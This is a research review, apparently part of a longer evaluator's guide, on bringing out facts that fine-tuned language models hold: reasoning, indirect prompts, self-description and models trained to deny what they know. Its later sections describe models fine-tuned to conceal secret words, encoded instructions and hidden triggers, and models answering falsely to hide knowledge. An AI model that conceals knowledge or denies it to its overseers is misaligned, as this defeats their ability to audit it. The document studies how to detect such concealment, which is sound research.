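A question about a single fact has no steps to work through, so it is less obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, all of which can answer with thinking on or off. They used 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and EntityQuestions, which covers spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. All the facts came from pre-training.

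They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k. Thinking raised it for every model on both sets. The gap often widened as k grew, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled the score. To sum up the gain in one number, they wrote on(k) and off(k) for pass@k with and without thinking and calculated

Ω = Σ k · [on(k) − off(k)] / off(k) ÷ Σ k

where both sums run from k = 1 to 100. Ω is the average relative improvement, with more weight on larger numbers of attempts. It was higher for weaker models, which presumably had more stored facts that they could not reach directly. About a tenth of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need more than one step, but the questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than the others. Breaking a question into parts can't be the main explanation, then, although the complex questions were few.

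Reasoning may help because it gives the model more computation. Each token the model writes takes another pass through its layers, and later tokens can draw on the hidden states of earlier ones, so even meaningless text adds processing before the answer. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason, replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had it answer again. The share of correct answers rose from 0.206 with thinking off to 0.262 with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions.

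To check whether these gains came from the thinking mode itself, which the model's training might have favoured, the researchers also tried a single "Let me think." with thinking still on. This did worse than repeating the phrase. For example, when asked what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the US National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model said 2019 when it answered directly and was also wrong after a single "Let me think.", but it correctly said 2018 after the repeated phrase. Its own reasoning about this question had contained no useful facts, only a restatement of the question and a plan to search the web.

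Adding filler improved results on SimpleQA-Verified up to about 2,048 tokens, but results became steadily worse at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. With its own reasoning, the model gave the right answer 27.9% of the time on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, on nearly the same questions. Filler thus produced most of the improvement in single answers, but filler of any length fell short of real reasoning when measured by Ω.

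Filler may not have the same effect on an ordinary fine-tuned model. Gekhman and colleagues tested it only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model trained to reason, and earlier studies of models without such training found that filler had no effect. Jang and colleagues also found, in experiments with invented capitals, that thirty tokens of unrelated text before the request changed almost nothing, but their models were small and the passage was short.

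### Recalling related facts

When the model reasoned about a simple question, it mostly listed possible answers and mentioned related facts. Such facts might make the right answer easier to retrieve, just as thinking of one word can bring a related word to mind. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming. In their clearest example, a question about the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name when it answered directly. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra.

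To test whether the facts themselves helped, the researchers had a language model extract them from the reasoning. They removed facts that only repeated the question and statements that gave away the correct answer or the answer the model had settled on. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash in two ways, as extra context with thinking off and as a replacement for its reasoning with thinking on. For comparison, they used meaningless text of about the same length.

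The facts worked better than the meaningless text in both cases. On EntityQuestions, the short list of facts worked as well as the full reasoning it replaced. In the Nepalese example, the model correctly named the tenth king when given the list that left him out, but named the seventh when given meaningless text. A list could still contain the answer in a fact unrelated to the question, so the researchers also tried removing every fact that mentioned the answer. This reduced the benefit, but the remaining facts still worked considerably better than meaningless text.

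A model that recalls facts for itself can also get them wrong. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every fact from its own reasoning with a web search, and compared reasoning in which all the facts were true with reasoning that contained at least one false one:

| Question set | Correct answers when all facts were true | Correct answers when at least one was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
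| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers, which would exaggerate the difference. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question, and the difference shrank but did not disappear. A false fact may still be only a sign that an attempt has gone wrong, rather than the cause, but it is a useful warning either way. When the researchers kept only reasoning whose facts were all true, accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions.

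In *Thinking to recall*, an article for general readers, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) suggest rewarding models during training for reasoning with true facts. An evaluator can apply the same idea without further training by checking the facts in a model's reasoning, but a web search can't verify invented facts. If the reasoning describes Drovania as landlocked, only the training documents can show whether that is right.

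Other studies of pre-training facts found that thinking can help or harm. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without thinking on factual questions. Thinking helped in 18 pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 percentage points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 11.0, largely because it declined to answer more often when thinking. The benefit was greatest for fairly hard questions and vanished for the most obscure ones, presumably because the models had never stored those facts.

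A small average change can hide many changes in both directions. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) counted them separately for Qwen3 models on TriviaQA:

change in accuracy = share (wrong → right) − share (right → wrong)

Thinking helped the model answer some questions it had missed when asked directly, but made it miss others it had answered correctly. When the model was unsure, longer reasoning could make it confuse one person or place with another. An evaluator who tests only with thinking on will therefore miss some facts that a plain question would have revealed.

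### Training a model to search what it has learned

The most relevant experiment for fine-tuned facts is by Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on about 7,000 documents describing invented categories. The documents might state the equivalent of "dogs are mammals" and "mammals are warm-blooded", but with made-up words. The test questions were about conclusions that followed from the documents but did not appear in them, such as that dogs are warm-blooded.

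The researchers then taught the model to explore its own knowledge. Another Gemini model, which could see the correct answers, wrote a few examples of reasoning. In these examples, someone recalls facts about one thing at a time, asks further questions, proposes an answer and checks it. Fine-tuning on them taught the model to reason the same way. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which the model reasoned through 974 questions and training made the attempts that ended in correct answers more likely.

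Two comparisons used reinforcement learning on fine-tuned models that answered without reasoning. One model had learned only the original documents, and the other had also been trained on inferences that a model had drawn from them in advance. A third comparison put all the documents in the prompt. The questions usually had several correct answers, and the score depended on how many of them the model found and how many wrong ones it added.

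The reasoning model did much better on syllogisms than the models that answered directly, and about as well as a model with all the documents in its context. It also did well on some reversed questions, if it could reach the answer through another chain of facts.

Chaudhry and colleagues had also fine-tuned the model on a second set of about 7,000 documents, which they left out of both stages of reasoning practice. The model reasoned about the facts in these documents almost as well as about those in the first set, but adding inferences to the training documents gave no measurable benefit on the second set. The reasoning model's result on the second set is the strongest evidence that it had learned a general way to use stored facts, because its practice had not taught it the answers. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the practice and how much from reasoning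 itself, because the fine-tuned models in the comparison all answered without reasoning, and none used Gemini's ordinary thinking mode.

Strict reversals, in which no other chain of facts leads to the answer, remained difficult. The researchers tested them on the invented celebrities from the original study of the reversal curse. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model could not name a person from a description, even in 16 attempts. When it reasoned first, it sometimes could, but its single-attempt success rate was low, far below that of a model given the facts in its prompt.

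In one successful answer, the reasoning model was asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through more than twenty names, recalled each person's description and rejected those that did not fit, until it came to Dominic Mullins. The model had learned to go from name to description, and checking each name this way meant it never had to recall a name from a description. This works only if the right name comes up as a candidate, which the researchers had made more likely by also training the model to produce random names from the list. The model also has to recall each description correctly, and in this example it credited two people with founding the same restaurant chain before correcting itself.

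An evaluator could try the same approach with Drovania. When asked which country has Pelsk as its capital, the model could list countries and recall the capital of each. If its fine-tuning covered only a few invented countries, there would be few of those to check, but the model would first have to recall them.

### Better recall without any reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also bring out facts that a model rarely states, even when the model answers without reasoning first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights to answer factual questions directly, rewarding only correct answers. The facts came from pre-training. The researchers removed every test question about a fact that also appeared in the practice questions, so the models could not have learned the test answers during practice.

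Recall improved by about 27% on average, relative to the models' starting scores. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Asking the original models to reason step by step helped less, and less consistently. Some of the improvement may come from the models learning what kind of answer is expected, although training on one set also raised scores on others.

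The practice helped most with questions the models could already sometimes answer correctly. Yang and colleagues had sampled 128 answers to each question beforehand. Among the questions a model at first got wrong, the practice corrected about 84% of those where the right answer had come up at least 65 times, and about 52% of those where it had come up 9 to 16 times. It also corrected 6–13% of those where the right answer had never come up. After the practice, the models often found as many right answers in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 before. With 256 attempts, the original models found nearly as many as the models did after practice.

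The practice had therefore mostly moved stored answers up the model's ranking. For these questions, the difficulty was selecting the answer rather than storing it or reasoning about it. The most useful practice questions were those the model had never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the practice data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement, because the model eventually gave some right answers and the reward made them more frequent. The method failed on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4–5%, probably because correct answers were too rare to reward.

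Questions that combine two facts pose a different obstacle, because the model has to use the first fact to retrieve the second. Balesni and colleagues gave models hundreds of direct answers to such questions as practice, but this did not help with new ones. Chaudhry and colleagues rewarded models for correct direct answers, but they remained well behind the reasoning model on syllogisms. Better access to each fact is apparently not enough. For evaluators, this suggests that reasoning is nearly indispensable when a question combines separately fine-tuned facts, while for a single fact it is one of several methods worth trying, alongside other wordings and repeated sampling.

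### Choosing an initiator

If the model has a thinking mode, the evaluator should start by running every question with it on and off. But fine-tuning can damage the mode. *GRADE* (2026) reports a severe case with a model fine-tuned by LoRA to classify the replies of AI tutors. Turning on thinking lowered one score from 0.72 to 0.22. The reasoning block was empty, and the model wrote out solutions to maths problems instead of giving the labels. Before fine-tuning, turning on thinking had made almost no difference. A similar fault could make a fact learned in fine-tuning look lost, though this task did not test recall. Evaluators can spot the fault by reading a few replies, and developers can guard against it by mixing some of the model's original reasoning data into the fine-tuning, as Chaudhry and colleagues did.

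For a model without a thinking mode, a plain step-by-step instruction is a reasonable first choice, with a supplied opening phrase if the model doesn't follow it. Testing ten synonyms of "think carefully" is of little use if they all switch on the same mode. Varying what the prompt asks the model to recall is probably more useful. For a single fact, the prompt could ask the model to write down everything it remembers about Drovania before it names the capital. For the river that runs through the capital, it could ask for the capital first and then the river. Both suggestions are inferences from the work on priming and on combined questions, as nobody seems to have compared such prompts on fine-tuned facts.

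The model also needs enough tokens to finish. A limit of 500 may cut off the answer, which the grader will then count as wrong. Forcing the model to continue for longer than it needs probably doesn't help either, since results declined with long filler. It is better to use the same number of tokens on several separate attempts, because one of them may start from a more useful fact. The evaluator should search the reasoning as well as the final answers, since the model may mention Pelsk in its reasoning but give another city as its answer.

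Reasoning is likely to fail when the model never stored the fact, when the question reverses a fact and the model doesn't generate the right name as a candidate, or when thinking makes the model more likely to decline. It can also fail on a fact that the model would have stated correctly without reasoning. For an auditor, a correct direct answer still counts as evidence that the model learned the fact, even if the model later reasons to a wrong answer.

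## Asking indirectly: association, continuation and role

An indirect prompt gives the model a task in which a fact is useful or likely to come up, and the evaluator looks for the fact in the result. By contrast, when a model reasons before it answers, the evaluator is still asking for the fact. Several experiments have found that fine-tuned models can use what they learned in indirect tasks, but researchers have hardly tested whether indirect prompts bring out facts that plain questions miss.

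### Two kinds of indirect prompt

An associative prompt has the model name whatever is related to a cue, or continue a text. A projective prompt has the model speak as someone else or about someone else, or decide a case, so that the content of its reply reveals the fact. Here are two examples of each for the capital of Drovania.

| Kind | Prompt | Where Pelsk could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Associative | "List ten things that come to mind when you think of Drovania." | On the list |
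| Associative | "Continue this report: 'Thousands of people marched on the Drovanian parliament on Sunday.'" | As the scene of the march |
| Projective | "You have just started work at the Drovanian foreign ministry. Write to your parents about your new flat." | In the letter |
| Projective | "A charity wants its Drovanian office within walking distance of the ministries. In which city should it rent?" | As the choice of city |

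There is no sharp line between indirect prompts and ordinary questions. The charity's question takes only one more step to answer than "What is the capital of Drovania?", because the model also has to connect ministries with capitals.

Both names come from psychology. In a word association test, a person responds to a cue word with the first word that comes to mind. In a projective test, the person interprets something ambiguous, such as an inkblot, and the psychologist treats the interpretation as a clue to the person's personality. Psychologists still dispute whether projective tests measure what they are supposed to measure.

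The names are not standard in research on language models, and the researchers who use them mostly study bias or personality. For example, *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) applied a picture-based projective test to models that accept images. A survey, *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), makes a division similar to the one used here, saying that hidden bias can show in word associations, generated text and decisions.

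### How indirect tests compare with direct ones

The best-known associative test for language models concerns social bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes how Bai and colleagues adapted it from a test for people. The model receives a list of words and has to write one of two names, such as Sara or John, after each. Most current models that passed direct tests of bias still paired the words in racist or sexist ways. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) also found that seven models showed no bias when asked outright, but mostly chose "transgender" for the negative words when they had to match positive and negative words with "cisgender" or "transgender".

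So an indirect prompt can bring out something that a direct question misses. In these studies, though, that was a general tendency from pre-training, which is quite unlike a single fact from fine-tuning. The result is also easy to overinterpret. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) points out that "indirect" describes how a researcher asks, while "implicit" refers to automatic processing in the mind, and that the word association test may be only indirect.

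Reasoning can weaken the effect. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that some models made less biased pairings when they reasoned first, so the pairings were closer to the models' answers to direct questions. Associative prompts are therefore worth running without reasoning too, even if reasoning helps with plain questions.

*GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a head-to-head comparison of projective tests and questionnaires. The researchers gave models descriptions of characters to play and tested which method better recovered the characters' traits. In the projective tests, the model made up stories about pictures, interpreted inkblots and completed sentences such as "I feel that my father is always ...". A second model scored the replies and turned the scores into a diagnosis. The researchers tried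 three small models in this second role, all working from the same replies. The personality tests used 15 characters, and the mental-health tests used 15 others. The last row of the table shows the results expected from random guessing.

| Method | Big Five trait levels correct | Letters of personality type wrong, out of 4 | Depression level correct | Suicide-risk level correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
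| Questionnaire | 37% | 0.73 | 13% | 20% |
| Projective, scored by Qwen3-8B | 33% | 1.20 | 20% | 40% |
| Projective, scored by Phi-4-mini | 24% | 2.20 | 40% | 27% |
| Projective, scored by Intern-S1-mini | 29% | 1.67 | 40% | 7% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 2.00 | 25% | 25% |

The questionnaire was better than the projective tests on personality. The researchers conclude that the projective tests were better on mental health, but this rests on very small numbers. The questionnaire got the depression level right for two of the 15 characters, which is worse than guessing, and the projective tests got it right for three to six. On suicide risk, the same replies gave one correct diagnosis or six, depending on which model interpreted them.

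The projective tests seemed harder to bias. When the prompt described a confidential counselling session, 88% of the changes in the questionnaire's suicide-risk answers were towards a healthier result. The projective results didn't shift consistently in either direction, but they agreed with the results under a neutral prompt only at about chance level, so part of their apparent resistance to bias may be noise. Every character's description was in the prompt, so the study is evidence about interpreting indirect answers rather than about recalling what a model learned in fine-tuning.

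### A city known only by its distances

Better evidence that fine-tuned knowledge shows up in indirect tasks comes from models that had to infer a fact. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about five cities that appeared only under code names, such as "City 50337". Each statement gave the distance or direction between one of these cities and a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances contained random errors of up to 200 kilometres. The model could work out that City 50337 was Paris only by combining several statements.

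When asked which city the code stood for, the fine-tuned models named the right one in 56% of answers, not counting refusals. When asked which of five dishes people commonly eat there, with the wrong options from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%. In both cases they answered without written reasoning and with no distances in the prompt.

The two figures are not comparable, though they are similar, because a guess among five dishes is right 20% of the time. The food question also requires less knowledge, since a model that had learned only that City 50337 is in France, and not that it is Paris, could still choose boeuf bourguignon. A correct answer about a consequence may therefore show only that the model has learned part of the fact.

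The table shows the study's four other tasks beside the city task. "Baseline" is the score a model could reach without having learned the particular fact. Treutlein and colleagues usually measured it by asking the same kind of question about other code names, or by testing a model without the fine-tuning.

| Task | Training data | Asked for the hidden fact | Asked to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from unnamed cities | Right city in 56% of answers | Right dish 57% |
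| Coins | Single flips of four coins, two of them biased | Exact bias: low, but above baseline | Bets and similar choices: GPT-4 very good, GPT-3.5 mostly above baseline |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions | Correct definitions for most of the simple ones | Could also invert functions |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, without code names | Picking the right pair from a list: poor, but above baseline | Could give the larger or smaller of the two possible outputs |
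| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Right value 80% (guessing gives 50%) | Could use the values in other tasks |

With biased coins, GPT-4 did very well when it had to place a bet or choose which coin to flip. It also did well when asked outright whether a coin was more or less likely to land heads, but it scored poorly when asked for the exact probability of heads, which was 0.7 or 0.8 for a coin biased towards heads. The bets probably went better because they require only the direction of the bias, not because they are indirect. The models had also learned the wrong numbers, putting the probability above 90% for a coin that landed heads 80% of the time.

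The coin task includes one informal comparison of a plain question with an indirect prompt. To find out what probability a model had learned, Treutlein and colleagues asked for it directly and also asked the model to write code for the coin, which has to include the probability. The code request seemed to work slightly better, so they used it, but the score was still low. They give no figures for the plain question.

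Comparing models revealed more than either wording did. When the choice was between 0.7 and 0.8, all the models preferred 0.8, but those trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly. A single answer could not have shown which coins a model had trained on, but this difference did for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning, putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt and again not letting the model write out its reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on the cities, coins and parity tasks. They take this as a sign that the fine-tuned models had worked out the facts during training, because recalling the examples and combining them while answering would probably have been too difficult.

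The ability is unreliable, as Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues, who explained learned risk-taking by a single steering vector, repeated the city and function tasks with Gemma 3 12B. After training with LoRA in every layer, the model answered almost none of the test questions correctly. With LoRA in one well-chosen layer, it did well on functions and had some success with cities, perhaps because it overfitted less. The first model probably never made the inference, in which case good indirect prompts would not have helped.

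### Models that describe their own training

A fact about the model itself is harder to ask about, because developers also train models how to describe themselves. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used 500 multiple-choice questions to train versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, some to always take the riskier option and others to always take the safer one. The training data avoided words such as "risk". Asked to describe their attitude to risk in one word, the GPT-4o models trained on risky choices answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. Those trained on safe choices always answered "cautious". The original GPT-4o gave a mixture of answers, most often "balanced" and "cautious".

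The full test had seven types of question. Three asked for a rating from 0 to 100, such as how much the model likes risk. Three asked for a word: whether the model prefers risk or safety, how it chooses lotteries, and what attitude its training had given it when choosing between two options. The last type was indirect, with a prompt that said risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse ones in French, then asked what photosynthesis is. Across all seven types, models trained on risky choices consistently appeared more risk-seeking than those trained on safe ones.

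Most of these questions mention risk, so they suit someone who already suspects what the training was about. An auditor without that suspicion would learn more from the question about the model's attitude, which doesn't mention risk or safety.

In a second experiment, training discouraged the model from saying the answer. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations from Make Me Say, a game in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word without saying it first. The training conversations stopped before the word appeared. After training with the word "bark", the models scored above 0.9 both at picking it from 100 words and at describing it without saying it, for instance as the outer layer of a tree. They scored lower on questions about the goal of the game, but still above the baseline.

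In a more open task, the model had to write a computer function that estimates whether a given message came from a user talking to it. The prompt mentioned neither a game nor a secret word, yet 60% of the functions contained "bark". This is the study's best example to follow when writing an associative prompt, because it gave the model an opportunity to use the secret word without revealing that there was one.

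Bozoukov and colleagues repeated the game with Gemma 2 27B and included more ordinary associative prompts, such as requests for a film title containing the secret word or a situation in which it would naturally come up. With LoRA in all layers, the model's replies matched its training 72% of the time for "ring" and 68% for "spring". These scores combine several kinds of prompt, including some that contain the word, so we can't tell from them whether film titles worked better than plain questions.

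### Where self-description fails

The models tended to attribute their own learned traits to other people. When Betley and colleagues asked a risk-seeking model about "my friend Lucy", it tended to describe her as risk-seeking too, although less strongly than itself. An auditor could therefore use a question about Lucy to look for a habit that the model does not report when asked directly. But an evaluator who took the answer literally would mistake the model's own trait for knowledge about Lucy. The effect almost disappeared when the training data also included six other people who made ordinary choices.

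The models were much worse at naming the persona or trigger that went with a behaviour. In one version of the game, they pursued one secret word as themselves and another when told to simulate "Quanta-Lingua". They could describe Quanta-Lingua in general terms, for example as involved with jewellery when its word was "ring", but they never named it when asked for language models known for discussing rings. Other models changed their secret word when a certain code appeared in the user's message, but they could not say what the code was.

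The models did better at recognising that their behaviour depended on something in the message, giving this a probability of 0.95. But models trained on the same data with the codes assigned at random gave it 0.75, so the first figure alone would make the question seem to reveal more than it did.

Self-description may also fail when a model has no distinctive training to report. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as whether they would give in to pushback. The correlation between predictions and behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing the models the exact test items raised it to 0.24, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models' predictions about themselves were apparently based on general expectations of how AI assistants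 behave.

The results on risk are consistent with this, because Betley and colleagues compared models with opposite training and found that their answers moved in opposite directions. Without such a comparison, a single self-description is weak evidence, since a model that calls itself cautious may just be describing the typical assistant.

### Showing the behaviour and asking for the name

Imran and colleagues taught GPT-4o descriptions of Pangolin, Albatross and Axolotl, then showed it sample replies. They asked for a name and a behaviour in one prompt, using variations of "What is your name and how do you behave?" The model usually recognised Pangolin but not the other two. Replies full of words beginning with vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. The model was better at describing the behaviour than at giving the name.

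That advantage may exist because the replies were in the prompt, so a model could describe them from the prompt alone, whereas the name had to come from its training. Imran and colleagues gave the same test to models that had not been trained on the descriptions, and these did not identify themselves as any of the chatbots. The name is therefore more informative than the description for finding hidden facts, although models usually failed to give it correctly.

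A second experiment removed the examples from the prompt. Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in seven stages on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. The model that had read about Axolotl reached a 50% share after four stages, while a model that hadn't read about it needed all seven. The first model's tendency to call itself Axolotl peaked after the second stage and then declined, and from the sixth stage on it was lower than at the start. What the model had read apparently still helped it learn the behaviour while asking for its name was becoming less useful. Imran and colleagues note that later training may have made the model forget the name, and they tested only one chatbot this way.

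They suggest two ways the model might link German replies to Pangolin. It could infer the behaviour and then recall who behaves like that, or training could have stored the name and the behaviour so close together that one activates the other. Asking which chatbot would not have written the replies, or whether the model is named after an amphibian, might separate these explanations, because an association alone would not be enough to answer either question.

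### Why a consequence can work where a name fails

Part of the explanation is that the training data described what Quanta-Lingua does but never went from the behaviour to the name, so a question asking for the name is subject to the reversal curse. A request for a description follows the same name-to-behaviour order as the training data.

A name also has to be exactly right, while a behaviour or consequence can usually be described in many ways. For example, "bold" and "reckless" both count as signs of risk-seeking. Accepting more answers makes the model's task easier, but it also makes a lucky answer more likely. In Make Me Say, the model had also practised not saying the word, and asking for a definition got round this. Training a model to deny what it knows creates a similar problem on purpose, and having it speak in another role is one way round that.

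Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning only pushes the model towards a concept it already has, such as risk or Tokyo. If so, any ability that draws on the concept can show the effect. For the city tasks, they trained a steering vector and added it wherever the code name appeared. Once the code name activates something that works like Tokyo, a question about food can draw on what the model already knows about Japan. The details are still unclear, because the trained vectors had little in common with the difference between the model's internal states for the code name and for the real name.

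This explanation doesn't apply to Pelsk, because the model knew nothing about it before fine-tuning. Here a consequence can be harder to get than the name. The charity's question requires the model to retrieve the capital and use it at once, and models often fail to do both when they cannot write out the steps. Asking which river runs through the Drovanian capital would therefore be a poor indirect prompt for a model that has to answer in one word.

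A model asked to write a letter or a news report can discuss the ministry and mention related facts that make the name easier to recall before it names Pelsk in the middle of a sentence. That sentence may also resemble the training text more than a question does. In Jang and colleagues' small models, the last few words before the answer mattered most. If the model happened to write "in the capital of Drovania, which is", it would come close to the trained wording without the evaluator having to know it. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens often enough to matter.

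### When indirect prompts are worth using

The main reason to use indirect prompts is variety. If a model fails a question because of how it is worded or structured, it is sensible to try a task that contains no question. Such tasks may also force the model to use a fact it could otherwise avoid. In a discussion of *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, one of the researchers expects prompts that depend on a secret to be especially good at making a model recall it internally.

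Indirect prompts also help auditors who don't know what they are looking for, because narrow training can affect behaviour far beyond its subject. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* mentions a model that learned to give 19th-century bird names and then behaved more generally as if it lived in that century. An auditor who asked only about birds would have missed the wider change.

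The main drawback is that the answers need interpretation. A model asked for a letter from Drovania may invent a city because letters mention places, or leave the capital out because the letter is about a flat. The invented city can be mistaken for wrong knowledge, and the omission for ignorance. Longer replies also take more time to mark, and someone has to decide what to do with ambiguous ones.

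No published study appears to have measured how many of the fine-tuned facts that plain questions miss can be recovered with associative or projective prompts. The city and risk experiments show that models can use what they learned in new tasks, but in most of them plain questions worked as well. The reports of bias concern pre-training, and the projective tests used characters described in the prompt. For a single fact like the capital, it is reasonable to try other question forms and written reasoning first, and to add a few indirect prompts if those fail.

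### Writing prompts that do not contain the answer

An indirect prompt is longer than a plain question and has more places where its writer can accidentally include the answer. The table shows some ways this can happen, along with two prompts that fail for other reasons.

| Flawed prompt | Problem | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue: 'Crowds in Pelsk cheered the Drovanian president.'" | It contains the answer | "Continue: 'Crowds outside the palace cheered the Drovanian president.'" |
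| "You are the mayor of Drovania's capital, which starts with P. Introduce your city." | The letter helps a model that is guessing | The same prompt without the letter |
| "A traveller follows the river Orm to the Drovanian parliament. Where does she arrive?" | The training documents mention the Orm together with Pelsk, so the river alone may bring out the name | "A traveller is visiting the Drovanian parliament. Where should she book a hotel?" |
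| "Describe everyday life in Drovania." | A good answer need not mention the capital | "Write out the postal address of the Drovanian finance ministry." |
| "A firm is opening an office in Drovania. Which city should it choose?" | The largest city or main port may be a better choice than the capital | "An embassy is moving to be near the Drovanian government. Which city should it choose?" |

Before running the prompts, the evaluator should search them for the answer, including other spellings and derived words such as "Pelskian". The search should include any worked examples and the instructions that come before the prompt, which are easy to overlook. If the training documents are available, the evaluator should also search the prompts for names that regularly appear near the answer in those documents.

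The evaluator then gives the same prompts to the control model. If it also writes "Pelsk", the prompt is giving the answer away. A useful second test is to swap code names, as Treutlein and colleagues did. The evaluator replaces Drovania with another invented country from the same fine-tuning and checks that the model now gives a different capital. A model that answers "Pelsk" for every country has learned that the name is common in its training data, but may not have learned what it refers to.

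Some prompts have to contain the answer. To test whether a model wanted the user to say "bark", Betley and colleagues told it that the user had said the word and asked how close this was to its goals. They then asked the same question about a user who had never said it. A model that only reacted to the word would have given similar ratings both times. For Drovania, the evaluator could ask how convenient Pelsk would be for an embassy, and then about another Drovanian city from the training documents.

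It also helps to decide in advance which answers will count, because almost any letter from an imaginary country can seem meaningful to someone who knows what should be in it. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't do this, but can collect many replies from the fine-tuned model and the control model, look for names or themes that are much more common in the fine-tuned model's replies, and then ask about those directly.

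## When training taught the model to deny what it knows

A model may say it cannot name the capital of Drovania, however the question is worded, and still book an ambassador's flight to Pelsk, the capital. The fact is available to the model and shapes its answers, but training has rewarded the model for denying that it knows. This differs from a retrieval failure, in which the question does not bring the fact out.

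Researchers who train models to keep a secret know what the secret is, so they can measure which methods uncover it. The best methods are simple and work very well on some of these models, but their success depends heavily on how the model learned the secret and how it learned to deny it.

### Telling denial from failed retrieval

One sign of denial is that the model uses a fact but doesn't state it when asked. To check for this, the investigator gives the model several tasks that need the fact without asking for it, then asks for it in several forms. A retrieval problem should depend on the form, so the model may complete a sentence with the fact but fail to give it as a list entry. Trained denial should depend on the topic instead, so denial is the likelier explanation if the model names Drovania's main river in every form but refuses to name the capital in any of them.

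An investigator can also remove the model's reason for denying what it knows. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when they came without context and wrongly when the user hinted at a harmful purpose. The questions were the same, so ignorance can't explain the wrong answers. Wang and colleagues add that a model must already have had the knowledge if general honesty training, with no examples about the fact, makes its answers more accurate.

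A developer who kept a copy of the model from before the denial training can run an easier test by asking that copy for the fact. If it cannot state the fact either, the denial training is not the main obstacle.

Having a model finish a half-written sentence is among the best methods against trained denial, but it also brought out capitals that small models could not retrieve with other forms of prompt. Its success therefore does not show whether a model was trained to deny a fact or could not retrieve it.

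### Three models and a guessing auditor

*Eliciting secret knowledge from language models*, published in October 2025, compares many methods on the same secrets. The researchers fine-tuned three kinds of model with LoRA.

| Secret | Original model | How the model uses the secret | Examples that teach it | Examples that teach denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word, such as "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | Gives hints in a guessing game without saying the word | 300 | 150 |
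| An encoded instruction in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Follows it, for instance by replying in the style of a telegram | 43,092 | 5,000 |
| The user's gender | Gemma 2 9B | Fits its advice to a man or a woman | 500 | 225, of which 75 are about the assistant's own gender |

The word never appears in the training data, and no example states the user's gender, so these models had to infer their secrets. The encoded instruction, by contrast, is in the prompt. Fine-tuning taught that model to decode such instructions, follow them and not reveal them.

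Before testing any method, the researchers checked that the models used their secrets. They asked the word models for a hint about a word of their choice, gave the instruction model 20 new encoded instructions, and asked the gender models 400 two-option questions, such as how much iron the user should eat each day. The fine-tuned models did far better than the original models and about as well as originals given the secret in the prompt.

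A smaller language model then acted as the auditor. It was given the kind of secret to look for, one exchange with the secret-keeping model, and any output from the method under test. It had one guess at the word and one at the gender, where a random guess is right 50% of the time. For the instruction it had five guesses, and GPT-4 scored the closest one for similarity in meaning, so the instruction figures are average similarity scores, not shares of correct guesses. Direct prompts pressed the secret-keeping model to reveal its secret, while ordinary prompts were everyday requests or, for the word, requests for a hint.

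| Prompts | What the auditor saw | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The reply only | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Direct | A reply after many examples of assistants revealing secrets | 1.5 | 18.0 | 56.1 |
| Direct | A reply sampled at a high temperature | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
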